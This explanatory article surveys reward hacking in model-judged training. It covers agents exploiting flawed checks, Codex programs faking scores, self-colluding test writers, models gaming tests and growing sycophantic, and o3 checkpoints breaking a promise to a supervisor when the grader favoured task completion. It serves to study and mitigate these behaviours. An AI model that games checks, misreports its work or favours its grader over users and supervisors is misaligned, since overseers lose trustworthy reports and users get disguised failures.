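Klissarov and colleagues also repaired the task by adding the condition that the agent must not be hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, but less often. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. The lower success rate is a fairer measure of what Motif can do.

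This repair takes almost no computation, but someone has to know it is needed. The original success rate showed no sign of a problem, and the researchers discovered the trick only by looking at what the agents did.

### Random errors and learnable errors

In the Oracle task, the faulty judgement came from a hand-written check, but ELLM's rewards can be wrong because of a model's mistakes. Du and colleagues trained a captioner that produces full sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood". These vary more than the simulator's fixed phrases, so the researchers lowered the similarity needed for a reward to 0.5.

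Even so, ELLM missed some achievements, such as chopping grass. When it rewarded achievements that hadn't happened, this was often because they shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect" with what the agent had done.

Suppose the goals are "collect wood" and "collect stone", and the caption "You collected some wood" has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second. ELLM uses the closest match, so the agent correctly receives 0.9 for collecting wood. ELLM then removes "collect wood" from the list. The next time the agent collects wood, the closest remaining goal is "collect stone", so the agent receives 0.6. The agent now has less reason to look for stone, which is harder to get.

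An agent can't exploit a missed achievement, but it may never learn to chop grass if it gets no reward for doing so. Du and colleagues also limited the damage from false rewards by using the captioner only for actions that had succeeded in the game, so agents could get credit for the wrong achievement but not for doing nothing.

Voyager, the Minecraft system that uses GPT-4 to propose tasks and check results, makes similar mistakes but doesn't train on them. Its verifier sometimes fails to count spider string as proof that the character has beaten a spider. GPT-4 has also proposed making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game. Voyager gives up on a task after four rounds, so an impossible task wastes at most 4 of the 160 rounds in a run.

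Voyager is mildly biased towards false approvals because it tries again after every rejection. If the verifier wrongly approved 5% of failed attempts, the chance of at least one wrong approval in four failed attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The faulty program would then enter the skill library, where later programs could use it.

Reinforcement learning creates a much stronger bias of this kind. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score for an answer y into three parts:

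J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the quality that people care about, B is the judge's bias, and ε is random noise. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average value of B during training. An agent can learn to increase B because the bias depends on what the agent does. It can't learn to produce the noise, although noise does slow learning.

For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a judge approves its attempt, and two judges each wrongly approve 2% of an untrained robot's failures. The first judge's mistakes are random, so any kind of failure earns 0.02 on average. Success earns close to 1, so the robot should still learn the task. The second judge makes a mistake whenever the robot's arm blocks the camera, which happens in 2% of failures. Blocking the camera therefore earns 1 every time. If that is easier than the task, the robot will learn to do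 it, and the judge will end up approving almost every failure.

Both judges looked equally accurate before training, so testing a judge on recordings of an untrained agent can't establish that it is safe to train against. ROOT's video judge is less vulnerable because it compares finished policies and doesn't supply the reward they learn from, but a search that relies on its comparisons can still favor policies that it wrongly rates as better.

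### When one inflated score takes over a search

In Eureka, all 16 reward functions in a new round are revisions of the previous round's winner, so one candidate with a misleadingly high score can affect every later round. GPT-4 can't edit Eureka's fitness function, so the misleading score has to come from what the trained policy does, such as a humanoid throwing a package it was supposed to push.

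*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) measured how often this kind of exploitation happens in a related type of search. Its system, Vesper, uses coding agents to improve programs instead of reward functions. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634.

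Vesper keeps five populations of at most five programs each. For 70% of new programs, it chooses a parent from the top 20% of a population, which in a population of five is the best program. After every 50 new programs, it copies top programs to neighbouring populations. A program that earned the top score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code would therefore become the parent of most new programs in its population and could then spread to the others.

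With GPT-5.2-Codex, some programs exploited the scoring code and received scores above 10 billion. Vesper can have a second agent, which uses the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, review each program after scoring and decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail the review can't become parents.

The table compares searches with the same budget of 40 million tokens. Each row covers two runs. In the searches without review, the researchers removed scores above 3 before choosing the best result.

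| Model writing the programs | Can read records of past attempts | Review | Programs per run | Flagged as hacks | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
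| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

According to the paper's text, the review improved the stronger model's results, but the table shows a tie in one comparison and a loss in the other. The review used tokens that could have gone into new programs, and with the stronger model it reduced the number of programs by about a quarter.

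Even without a review, these searches found valid programs that beat the best human result, although one hack could in principle have taken over the search. They may have found these programs before the first hack appeared. Drawing 30% of parents from lower-ranked programs may also have helped.

For this task, a rule that rejects any score above 3 would catch the most obvious hacks with little effort. It wouldn't catch a program that falsely reported 2.7, and many tasks have no known upper limit. Reviewing the code is more useful in those cases.

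Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more hacks. The reviewer found none in the smaller model's programs, and that model's unreviewed searches had no impossible scores. However, the study compared two models on one task, and the reviewer may have missed subtler hacks.

### Tests written by an opponent

Developers now also use model-written rewards to train language models, basing the reward on the answer the model writes. For programming tasks, the reward is often the share of tests that the model's code passes. Good tests take people a long time to write, so several groups have had models write them.

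If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it can earn reward by writing trivial tests that its own code will pass. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-collusion. Earlier systems prevented it by hiding the code while the model wrote the tests, but those tests missed mistakes specific to that code. Code-A1 trains two models with opposing goals. The coder earns more when its code passes the tests, and the tester, which can read the code, earns more when the code fails.

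Code-A1 also keeps a list of tests that earlier solutions failed. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on these old tests and on the new ones. The tester's reward is

R = αV + (1 − α) × ½(P_old − P_new + 1),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid, and P_old and P_new are the code's pass rates on old and new tests. The main experiments set α to 0.5, giving the two parts equal weight.

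Suppose the code passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The coder receives (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, and the tester receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. If the code passed all the new tests instead, the coder would receive 0.9 and the tester only 0.6.

The validity part of the reward discourages tests with wrong answers. But when the researchers set α to 1, so that only validity counted, the tester wrote trivial tests and the coder's rewards became inflated.

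| Average score on three coding benchmarks | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Trained with fixed, existing tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model writes code and tests | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but its lead over the fixed tests was at most about one point. Letting the tester read the code helped, since the smallest model's score fell from 56.95 to 55.00 without it. In one example, a solution that handled repeated numbers incorrectly passed all the existing tests. The tester later learned to write inputs with many repeated numbers, which exposed the mistake.

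The experiments don't measure how much self-collusion Code-A1 prevents, because the single-model baseline couldn't see its code when it wrote tests. Code-A1 replaces the written tests, but it still needs a correct solution for each training problem to check the generated tests and fix wrong answers. It also requires training a second model.

### Measuring and reducing test gaming

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming directly. The models could either solve a programming problem properly or pass the visible tests without a general solution. GPT-4 classified the answers, and a separate set of tests measured how often the code was correct.

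Their defence has two stages. First, one model learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its weaknesses. At the same time, a classifier called the auditor learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In the second stage, a new model trains on the reward

R_gated = R × A^γ,

where R is the original reward, A is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how strongly the auditor affects the result. With γ = 1, an answer with a reward of 2 and a 10% chance of being genuine receives only 0.2. The formula has the opposite effect on negative rewards, since it would raise −2 to −0.2. Rewards therefore need to be positive for the penalty to work as intended.

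The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Answers that game the tests | Correct on separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with the average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO after retraining the reward model on known exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
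| PPO with the auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Ordinary PPO made the model better at programming but also far more likely to game the tests. Someone who looked only at the share of correct answers would have missed the gaming.

The auditor reduced gaming by 38.5 percentage points but raised the share of correct answers by only 1.3 points. One likely reason is that the model had mostly gamed problems it couldn't solve, and with the auditor it failed them. This is still useful, because users can recognise a failure more easily when it isn't disguised as a success. Results for two other models were similar.

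Even with the auditor, the gaming rate was almost five times as high as before reinforcement learning. The method also requires training an exploiting model and an auditor before the main training. GPT-4 classified the answers, so the measured rates also depend on a model's judgement.

Beigi and colleagues also found that exploitation can spread. A model trained to game programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with users even when they were wrong), although it was not rewarded for this. Auditors trained on one type of exploitation also helped suppress others.

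### Rubrics and their gaps

Tests don't work for tasks such as writing an essay or giving advice. For these, a judge model often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. The reward is the share of the total points that the answer earns. If a rubric for medical advice gives 3 points for identifying the likely cause, 2 for suggesting a next step and 1 for a polite tone, an answer that meets only the first two criteria receives 5/6. Adding a made-up reference to the answer doesn't lower this score, because no criterion covers false references.

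*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates gaps like this from mistakes in applying the rubric. It identifies the mistakes by comparing the training judge with three leading models from different families. Stronger judges made far fewer mistakes that the trained model could exploit, but still made some.

Better judges also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges that used it preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. A better judge therefore helps with only part of the problem, and someone also has to check what the rubric leaves out.

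*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect hacking during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to a separate set of questions. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the stronger judge's rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3. The initial gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but its growth suggests that the model is learning what the training judge in particular rewards.

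Checking a judge's scores against a stronger judge's takes relatively little compute, since the stronger judge grades only a sample of answers. But if both judges have the same bias, their scores will rise together and the bias won't show up in the gap between them.

### Models that side with their grader

Motif's agents found the trick because it happened to earn a reward, without knowing that a program was checking for the Oracle. A language model's training data includes text about graders and training, so the model can try to work out what a grader rewards, even if the grader is new to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and introduces a way to measure it.

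It is difficult to measure whether a model aims to please the grader or to help the user, because both aims often produce the same behaviour. Telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, since the model may treat the statement as a test. The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.

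The experiment uses two copies of each model. The first copy's documents say that the grader prefers one of two equally good programming styles and that users prefer the other. The second copy's documents say the reverse. Suppose the first copy uses the style that its grader supposedly prefers 80% of the time, and the second copy, whose users supposedly prefer that same style, uses it 30% of the time. The grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

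The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users want, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results changed much less when the documents instead set users against the developer's leadership. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

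In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. In the documents, the grader and the developer's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or completing the task mattered more.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
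| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. It broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% result, so the documents made it honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty, but didn't make it dishonest. The researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, since both of the early version's results were well below its original rate of broken promises.

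To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that another group had trained to exploit rewards. That model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, gpt-oss-120b.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that a second reward-hacking model changed much less. The researchers stress that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

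These results come mainly from programming tasks and from versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of it elsewhere. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model hadn't mentioned one.

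Reading a model's written reasoning can miss this behaviour. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing models for reward-seeking during training. Their method requires training two copies of the model for each comparison, on about 20 million tokens per copy. The tests can reveal that a model acts to satisfy its grader, but they don't stop it from doing so.
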